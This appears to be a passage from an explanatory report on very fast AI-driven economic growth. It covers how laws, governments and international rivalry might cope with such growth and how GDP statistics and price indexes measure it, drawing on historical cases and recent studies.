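- **Competition law.** A company could come to dominate a market and lose it again before a court had ruled on the first complaint.
- **Pollution limits per unit of output.** China aims to cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP by more than 65 percent between 2005 and 2030. A 65 percent cut offsets only about one and a half doublings of GDP.

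### Four ways to repair them

The simplest way to keep a figure in a law from going out of date is to tie it to something that grows with the economy. The United States already does this with the size above which companies must report a merger to the government. Congress set that threshold at $50 million in 2000. It now follows gross national product and had reached $126.4 million by 2025.

Indexing works only if the adjustments come quickly. If output doubles every year, a benefit that follows average income with a one-year delay is half of what lawmakers intended. With a one-month delay, it is 6 percent too low. Lawmakers also have to choose which measure benefits should follow. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* finds that tying benefits to prices or wages would save enough to cover the rise in the deficit, but only because recipients would get a smaller share of a larger economy.

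Some standing rules don't need adjusting as the economy grows. Since 2010 a US acid rain programme has limited total sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants to 8.95 million tons a year, however much electricity they produce. Such a cap can stay the same at any growth rate, although companies would press harder to loosen it as it became more expensive to obey. Standing rules can also fail because they measure the wrong thing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of rules that apply to AI systems trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Developers can now improve a system by using more computation when it runs, which such a threshold doesn't count.

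Some choices need judgment, such as where to put a power station. AI could draft the analysis, answer objections and check the result in hours, but laws often require fixed waiting periods. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that the US drug regulator has to announce meetings of its advisers at least 15 days ahead. That may be one reason a key meeting on a COVID-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to remove such obstacles before they need to make decisions quickly. But if officials approved whatever an AI system recommended, whoever controlled the system would really be making the decisions.

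The remaining option is to slow growth to a pace institutions can handle. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a company that expands a risky technology and cannot reverse the expansion. People learn about the danger both by using the technology more and by waiting for side effects to appear. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may care too little about harm to others or have an unusual amount to gain from success.

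Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy does better in the worst case than capping how far a company may expand a technology in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. A company that stays below the cap does so because waiting might reveal a danger, and its caution also benefits everyone else. In their model, of the policies that do equally well in the worst case, this is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. But the model has one company and one regulator, so it leaves out the pressure from a rival country with no cap.

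### What hyperinflation and war production show

During hyperinflations, people have adapted to prices that doubled very fast. German wholesale prices rose about 27-fold between January and July 1923, doubling every five or six weeks, and then rose far faster. Employers started paying wages daily. Booksellers gave each book a base price and multiplied it by a number that their trade association kept updating. The state of Oldenburg had already borrowed money in 1922 by promising to repay lenders the price of a fixed weight of rye.

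Brazil later did something similar on purpose. In early 1994, when prices were rising by about 40 percent a month, the government introduced a unit of account and announced its value in the old currency every day. Wages and then most prices moved to the new unit. On 1 July the unit became the new currency, the real, and inflation soon fell to a few percent a month.

Courts and tax offices adapted more slowly than shops. If prices double every month, a tax paid three months late has lost seven-eighths of its value. German courts long held that a debtor could repay an old mortgage in worthless marks. The highest court abandoned this position on 28 November 1923, about two weeks after a new currency had ended the inflation.

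Short contracts, frequent payment and daily indexing would also help during very fast real growth. But hyperinflation is easier to correct for, because most relative prices stay roughly the same and people can use one number, such as the price of a dollar, to update nearly every price. In a real boom, cars might get cheaper while haircuts got more expensive, so the choice of index would determine who gained. A real boom would also involve building more factories, and officials might have to approve 27 times as many power stations, which German officials didn't have to do during the hyperinflation of 1923.

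American war production is a better guide to physical growth. US factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, doubling output every year on average. Military spending rose from less than 2 percent of GDP to about 37 percent. Passenger car production fell from more than 3 million in 1941 to 139 in 1943.

The government managed this partly by acting first and correcting mistakes later. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress let the military sign contracts without competitive bids. From 1942 officials could reopen those contracts and take back excessive profits, and the government postponed antitrust cases that might disrupt production. In 1943 employers began deducting income tax from wages, whereas most people had previously paid it the following year. In an economy that doubles every year, collecting the tax a year earlier would double its share of current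 output.

Even so, real GDP rose by only about 75 percent between 1940 and 1944, or 15 percent a year. The country started with about one worker in seven unemployed, and most people agreed on what to produce and accepted that the emergency powers would be temporary. The war therefore shows that a government can cope when one sector doubles every year, but not that it could cope if the whole economy did. Fast change can also make emergency powers harder to take back. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that political elites could use a brief increase in their power to capture institutions permanently.

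### Leads between countries

If two countries' economies grow at the same steady rate and one is two years ahead, the leader's economy is larger by the percentage that each grows in two years. At today's growth rate, that is about 6 percent. If output doubles every year, the leader's economy is four times as large as the other's, and if output doubles every six months, it is 16 times as large.

Under steady growth, the leader's relative size stays the same, but if growth accelerates as economies get larger, the leader's relative size keeps increasing. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, two countries follow the same accelerating path, with one a single period ahead. The leader's economy is 20 times as large as the follower's after one period and about 150 times as large after two.

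A country can also get ahead by consuming less. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder compares two countries of equal size that could each grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years the first produces about twice as much as the second, and by the same arithmetic it would produce more than seven times as much after five years.

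No country could reinvest all its output, because people have to eat. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think authoritarian governments could hold consumption down more easily than democracies and might ignore environmental rules. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss this advantage and consider whether an authoritarian country could use advanced AI to build industry faster than its rivals, even if a rival developed the AI first.

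By one estimate, a country whose economy is twice the size of its rival's could be 30 years ahead in technology, enough for military dominance. Rich economies now take roughly that long to double. The estimate holds only if the extra output comes from better technology rather than more factories of the same kind. The US economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, which is three doublings, but US technology is clearly not 90 years ahead. More factories would still matter in a long war, since they could produce more drones and shells.

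Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether a leading country could come to produce nearly all of world output without attacking anyone. Even if larger economies grow faster, a country would need more than half of world output to do this alone. The United States has a quarter, and the rest of the world could trade among itself and grow faster. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar gain in size relative to the rest of the world would take the US share to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

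The strongest objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world is that followers can copy technologies the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did when they were catching up. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping foreign factories build robots. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only if its government made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

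A reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that secrets would be much easier to keep once AI systems did all the research, because no human would know enough to leak them. In that case, even a small country with a head start of some years could outgrow everyone else, unless others attacked it or cut off its trade. Both are serious risks for a small country, which would have to import most of its machines.

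MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a country that saw itself falling behind might start a war while it could still win. If its rival's output doubled every year, the country would have to decide within months.

### Governments that need their citizens less

Governments need people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and Binder thinks this dependence has helped make rulers accountable. If machines did the work and fought the wars, a government could ignore its people, as some rulers who live off oil revenue already do. He warns that "full automation could make every state a petrostate". MacAskill and Moorhouse add that even a dictator now depends on officers and officials who might refuse an order, while an automated army and civil service could be built to obey every order.

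Not all oil states have turned out this way. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, with most of the revenue in a public fund. Its example suggests that accountability can survive if strong institutions exist before the money arrives. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers and soldiers, so full automation would be a harder test.

### Whether countries could hold growth back

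Binder expects regulation to slow the spread of robots but thinks stopping it would be very hard. If one US state banned robots, factories would move to another state. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have far more industry. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from building or importing robots, and there would always be an incentive to break the agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse think any country that waived its permit rules and grew as fast as possible would soon have most of the world's industry.

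Other countries would have some time to respond if one economy began growing much faster than the rest. A country with 1 percent of world output that doubled its output every year, while the rest of the world grew by 3.1 percent a year, would take about seven years to overtake all the others combined. After three years it would still produce only about 7 percent of world output. The first doublings would probably take longer than a year. While it was catching up, the country would need chips and machine tools from abroad. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a few governments acting together could delay a small country considerably by restricting exports. They could do much less against China or the United States, and their own companies would lose sales.

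Ordinary regulation might also hold growth back more than Binder's figures suggest. Forethought, introducing an interview with him, says a doubling time of about a year is possible even under heavy regulation. His data come from American industry, which already has many rules to follow, but they cover only what it costs to build and run factories that officials have approved. They don't show how many more factories officials would approve. On the other hand, a speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* says the roadblocks people expected to slow AI's spread don't seem to exist in practice so far. That is easier to believe of software than of factories, which need land, power lines and the consent of neighbours.

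Countries have limited a dangerous technology before. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them today. Bombs need rare materials that inspectors can track, and the most advanced chips similarly come from very few factories. But a country that gave up automated industry might lose most of its future income, a sacrifice that giving up nuclear weapons doesn't require. A cap on the speed of growth would sacrifice less income than a ban, so it might be easier to keep, provided that each country could check what the others were building. Checking would be easier for large factories and power stations, which are hard to hide.

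MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could help governments make agreements with each other. Two governments could share their secrets with AI negotiators that would report only the final deal and retain nothing else. They could also build limits into their automated armies that the other side could verify. Neither method exists yet, and a treaty that locked in a bad bargain might be impossible to undo.

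In July 1963, after about five years of talks on banning nuclear tests, American, British and Soviet negotiators settled a partial ban in less than two weeks, and it was in force by October. But if output doubled every six months, five years of talks would be far too long. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that countries should agree on how to share power before growth speeds up. A country whose economy was already four times as large as the others' and still growing faster would have much less reason to sign such an agreement.

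## How statistics measure very fast growth, and where they fail

Real GDP combines the quantities of many different products, weighting each by its price. The choice of which year's prices to use matters little when relative prices barely change. But when one sector multiplies its output and its prices collapse, the same production can look like twofold or fiftyfold growth, depending on the year chosen.

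### From spending to real GDP

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) starts with how much people, businesses and governments spend on each kind of product. It divides this spending by a price index to get a quantity. If spending on cars rises by 6 percent and car prices rise by 2 percent, the quantity of cars has risen by about 4 percent. BEA then has to combine the quantities, but cars and haircuts have no common unit except their price.

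Suppose people spend $50 on computing and $50 on services. If computing output then rises 100-fold, its price falls to one hundredth, and services stay the same, people still spend $50 on each.

At the old prices, the new computing output is worth $5,000, so total output has risen from $100 to $5,050, or 50.5-fold. At the new prices, the old computing output was worth only 50 cents, so total output has risen from $50.50 to $100, or 1.98-fold. Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions. Official US figures use the Fisher index, which multiplies the two results and takes the square root:

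growth multiple = √[(Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀) × (Σp₁q₁ / Σp₁q₀)]

Here p₀ and q₀ are the old prices and quantities, p₁ and q₁ are the new ones, and Σ means adding up over all products. In the example, the Fisher index is √(50.5 × 1.98), which is 10.

At ordinary growth rates, the choice of prices hardly matters. If computing output rose by 4 percent and its price fell to match, total growth would be 2.00 percent at the old prices and 1.96 percent at the new ones.

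The differences become large if statisticians keep using old prices for decades. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated US growth in 1998 with four sets of prices. Growth was 4.5 percent at 1995 prices, 6.5 percent at 1990 prices, 18.8 percent at 1980 prices and 37.4 percent at 1970 prices. The last figure would count as explosive growth, but it is that high only because computing power was so expensive in 1970.

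BEA stopped using fixed prices in 1996. It now compares each period only with the one before and multiplies the results together, which makes real GDP a chained index. The choice of base year no longer affects measured growth, but the components of GDP, in "chained 2017 dollars", don't add up to the total. Whelan shows that subtracting real computer output from real GDP makes the rest of the economy seem to have grown more slowly in the late 1990s than it did.

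### When people spend a smaller share on the fast sector

The tenfold result depends on people still spending half their money on computing. If the price of computing falls faster than its output rises, its share of spending shrinks, and so does measured growth. In every row of this table, computing output rises 100-fold and services stay the same.

| Computing's price falls to | Final spending on computing | Growth at old prices | Growth at new prices | Fisher index, one step | Fisher index, many small steps |
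|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | $50 | 50.5-fold | 1.98-fold | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| 1/1,000 | $5 | 50.5-fold | 1.10-fold | 7.4-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 1/10,000 | $0.50 | 50.5-fold | 1.01-fold | 7.1-fold | 2.0-fold |

The last column assumes that prices and output change at steady rates and that statisticians update the weights continuously. Under these assumptions, most of the increase in computing comes when people spend little on it. The bottom row matches an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. At that value, if services stayed the same, even unlimited computing could at most double output.

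The last two columns differ because the weights change so much between the start and the end. If the changes in the second row all happened within one year, quarterly updates would give 3.8-fold growth, still above 3.3. Even if all their figures were accurate, statisticians would need to collect price data more often than they do now.

In the earlier example, a sector starts at 0.1 percent of output and quadruples every year at fixed prices. If its price instead fell as fast as its output rose, its share of spending would stay at 0.1 percent, and it would add less than 0.2 percentage points a year to chained GDP growth. The bet on 15 percent growth is settled by chained GDP per head, so a boom of this kind wouldn't be enough to win it.

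### New products and better ones

A price index should compare like with like, which is difficult when products keep changing. The simplest method is to follow the price of the same model from month to month, but this misses improvements that arrive with new models. BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* gives the example of travellers who switch from ships to planes. If they willingly pay twice as much to fly, it makes little sense to say that the cost of the journey has doubled.

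Another method, hedonic adjustment, estimates how much buyers pay for features such as speed and memory. Statisticians can then work out what last year's features would cost now. But they can still be slow to add new kinds of products to a price index. The economist Jerry Hausman estimated that leaving out mobile phones made the official US price index for telecommunications rise about 2.3 percentage points a year too fast.

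The classic measurement of quality change is in Nordhaus's *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996). Nordhaus measured the price of light itself instead of the price of candles, oil or bulbs. According to results quoted in Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014), someone in ancient Babylon had to work 41 hours to buy as much light as a 75-watt bulb gives in an hour. An American colonist at the time of the Revolution had to work about five hours, and an American in 1992 less than one second.

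Nordhaus found that traditional price indexes had overstated the rise in the price of light since about 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600. Over 192 years, that is an annual error of less than 4 percent, which would be easy to overlook in any one year. Light is unusually easy to measure because brightness is most of what people want from a lamp, but no similar unit exists for a doctor's visit or a computer program.

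Free services are harder still to measure, since people spend nothing on them. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) describes a project that asks people how much money they would accept to give up a free product. GDP also leaves out most unpaid work at home. It counts the full price of a restaurant meal but only the ingredients of a home-cooked one. If household robots replaced restaurants and nannies, GDP would count only the purchase of the robots, so measured output could fall even though families were just as well fed and cared for.

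Official statistics are poorly equipped to measure AI, as BEA's own staff say in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026). The detailed US accounts have no category for AI alone, although they distinguish three types of powered saw blade for woodworking. No agency collects prices specifically for AI products, and new surveys would take many years.

### An estimate of 2,600 percent growth in AI output

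A Bank of Canada staff paper published in June 2026, whose conclusions are not the Bank's own, gives a much higher estimate. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) put US "AI GDP" at $250.7 billion in 2025. After adjusting for quality, they find that it grew by 2,600 percent in 2024 and 2,658 percent in 2025, or about 27-fold a year, which means it doubled about every two and a half months. The newsletter Import AI reported growth of 2,000 percent a year, but that figure is for a narrower measure that leaves out AI companies' margins and doesn't subtract electricity and labour.

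Korinek and McKelvey treat AI as an island that buys electricity and labour from the human economy and sells it AI services. They estimate how much electricity AI data centres use, work out how many hours each type of chip runs, and multiply by the price of renting that chip. This gives $219 billion of computing in 2025. They assume half the computing goes to developing models and half to running them for users. They add 50 percent to the half used to run models for the companies' margins, then subtract the cost of electricity and labour.

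In current dollars, AI GDP grew by about 145 percent in 2025. The rest of the growth comes from the price adjustment. To measure prices for the models people use, Korinek and McKelvey track the cheapest model at each level of performance on standard tests. The price per token (a fragment of a word) fell by about 97 percent a year. Answers also became 2.2 times longer each year, so Korinek and McKelvey adjust the fall to 94 percent, which means a dollar bought about 16 times as much as a year earlier. Spending on running models rose 2.4-fold, so they estimate that this part of AI output grew 39-fold.

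Other ways of measuring the price give very different results. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines posted prices with a capability scale based on thousands of test scores for January 2025 to July 2026. The table applies both of Zhu's rates to the same 2.4-fold rise in spending.

| How prices are compared | Fall in price per year | Implied growth in output per year |
|---|---|---|
| The same model over time (Zhu) | 7% | 2.6-fold |
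| The same capability, averaged across listed models (Zhu) | 40% | 4-fold |
| The cheapest model at each level of performance, adjusted for longer answers (Korinek and McKelvey) | 94% | 39-fold |

The 40 percent figure is uncertain, with a 95 percent range from 10 to 59 percent. It drops to 29 percent if Zhu leaves out six tests whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data. The central estimate shows no fall between January and July 2026, and the data don't establish that the price per completed task fell. But Zhu's main index gives every listing equal weight. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, weighting by use gives a fall of about 95 percent a year. The true figure could be close to Korinek and McKelvey's, but the evidence is too weak to rely on.

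Even a correct price index wouldn't show how much the extra output was worth to people. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) points out that users may value more speed and power up to some point and care much less about gains beyond it. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain.

Their results put AI GDP in 2025 at $31 trillion in 2023 dollars, about as much as the whole US economy produces. That figure is the $42 billion of AI GDP in 2023 multiplied by a growth index. It doesn't mean AI has caught up with the rest of the economy, because nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. It also can't be added to the rest of GDP, for the reason Whelan gives.

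The choice of price weights matters even for a sector this small. AI GDP was about 0.35 percent of US GDP in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025. If all of it were final output, its growth in 2025 would add about 9 percentage points to US growth at 2024 prices but less than 1 point at 2025 prices. Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound is 4 points for 2025 and 2 points for 2024. They don't claim that official growth figures were off by nearly that much, because businesses use most AI output to make other things.

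Mismeasurement is a greater concern for the future. The benefits of computers and the internet depended on people using them, which limited how much GDP could miss. If AI replaces workers rather than relying on people to use it, its prices might fall more slowly, and growth that GDP had barely recorded could suddenly appear in it.

### Why GDP and living standards can separate

GDP includes new machines, even those that replace worn-out ones, as well as the things households consume. Suppose an economy produces $80 of consumer goods and $20 of machines. If machine output rises tenfold at unchanged prices, GDP rises from $100 to $280, although households consume the same amount as before. The machines might make people richer later or only make more machines. In a fast industrial expansion like the one Binder models, GDP could grow for years while consumption stayed flat.

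Living standards can also rise while GDP growth slows. In one of Trammell's examples, people at first consume only food, and its quantity grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1 percent a year. People have as much food as they would have had otherwise, and music as well. But as food becomes plentiful, they spend a growing share of their money on music, so GDP growth falls toward 1 percent, and banning string quartets would raise it even though everyone would be worse off.

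A chained index also depends on the path the economy took to its current state. If the quartets later disappeared, people would have the same food as if nobody had invented them, but measured GDP would be lower. Trammell shows that a chained index avoids this problem only under special conditions, such as everyone wanting the same mix of goods however rich they are.

He accepts that people in countries with higher GDP are usually better off, and that GDP and living standards have risen together over the long run, but he argues that this doesn't make GDP a good way to compare possible futures. Even though he thinks machines will probably take over all production, he sees a roughly 50% chance that GDP growth never exceeds about ten times its present rate. One reason is that people might keep shifting their spending to new products that are still scarce.

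This is a strong reason not to treat GDP growth as a complete measure of technological change, but a weaker reason to expect GDP to grow slowly, because nobody knows which new products people will want or how fast their supply will grow.

### How late the figures arrive

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes its first estimate of quarterly GDP about four weeks after the quarter ends, as its *Release Schedule* for 2027 shows, and revises it over the next two months. Revisions can be large even in ordinary times. BEA put growth in the second quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 1.5 percent in July and August, then raised it to 2.2 percent in September.

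U.S. third-quarter growth was revised from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, mainly because of new data on investment and consumer spending. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026), President Trump alleged that the change was deliberate and called for an investigation. The next estimate is due on 23 December.

Sometimes there is no early estimate. After the 2025 government shutdown, BEA cancelled its first estimate for that year's third quarter, according to its *Economic Release Schedule Updates* (2025). The first figure was then due on 23 December, 12 weeks after the quarter ended. An economy that doubled every six months would have grown by 38 percent in those 12 weeks.

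More detailed data take years. BEA planned to use business tax returns from 2023 for its September 2026 revision because the 2024 returns weren't ready, according to its *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026). The most detailed input-output tables, which BEA makes every five years, are older still. IMPLAN, a company that sells economic models, notes in its *Industry Scheme* that the latest set came out in early 2024 and describes 2017. Binder's estimates of how fast factories could multiply rely on the 2017 tables. If output doubled every year, the economy would be more than 60 times as large by the time such tables appeared, and many of the production methods in them would be out of date.

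These delays wouldn't hide a boom once it reached the whole economy. If output doubled every year, it would grow by 19 percent in a single quarter, and revising the annual rate by one percentage point would hardly matter. The delays would be a bigger problem for a central bank trying to keep prices stable, or for officials who needed to know which industry was about to run short of power.

### Other ways to measure the speed of growth

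No single figure can replace GDP, because people want to know different things about growth.

| Question | Most useful measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How close is industry to the Earth's physical limits? | Energy use | Misses output gained by using energy more efficiently |
| How fast is heavy industry expanding? | Tonnes of steel, copper and cement | A tonne of steel beams counts as much as a tonne of precision tools |
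| How much physical work can machines do without people? | Number of robots, and the hours they work | Robots differ greatly in what they can do |
| How much AI work is possible? | Computing capacity | Doesn't show whether the work is useful |
| Are ordinary households better off? | Consumption of the median household | Needs a price index and leaves out health and free time |
| Can a government service its debts? | GDP in current dollars | Also rises with inflation |

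Energy use and tonnage need no price weights, so they are easier to compare over long periods than output, and estimates of output in ancient economies are mostly guesswork. Grid operators also know how much electricity people are using long before the Bureau of Economic Analysis can estimate GDP. Trammell recommends energy use for judging how quickly people are using up the resources available to them.

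A single physical measure can still mislead. In Binder's model, electricity expands more slowly than machinery and metals, so someone who watched only electricity would notice a boom late. Counting only humanoid robots might lead someone to see a boom too early, because robot production started near zero.

One way to measure living standards is to price goods in hours of work, as Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2019) does using Nordhaus's figures. This avoids adjusting for inflation, but it would be of little use for people who no longer worked for pay. Trammell prefers a measure he developed with Charles Jones, which combines interest rates with how much people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. He tentatively accepts real GDP growth as a measure of how fast the world will seem to change, since what people spend money on may roughly match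 what they give their attention to.

Comparing several measures can also show what kind of growth an economy is having. If steel output, energy use and the number of robots doubled in a year while household consumption stayed flat, the economy would mostly be building machines. If consumption doubled too, households would be sharing in the growth, although statisticians would need median consumption to tell how widely.
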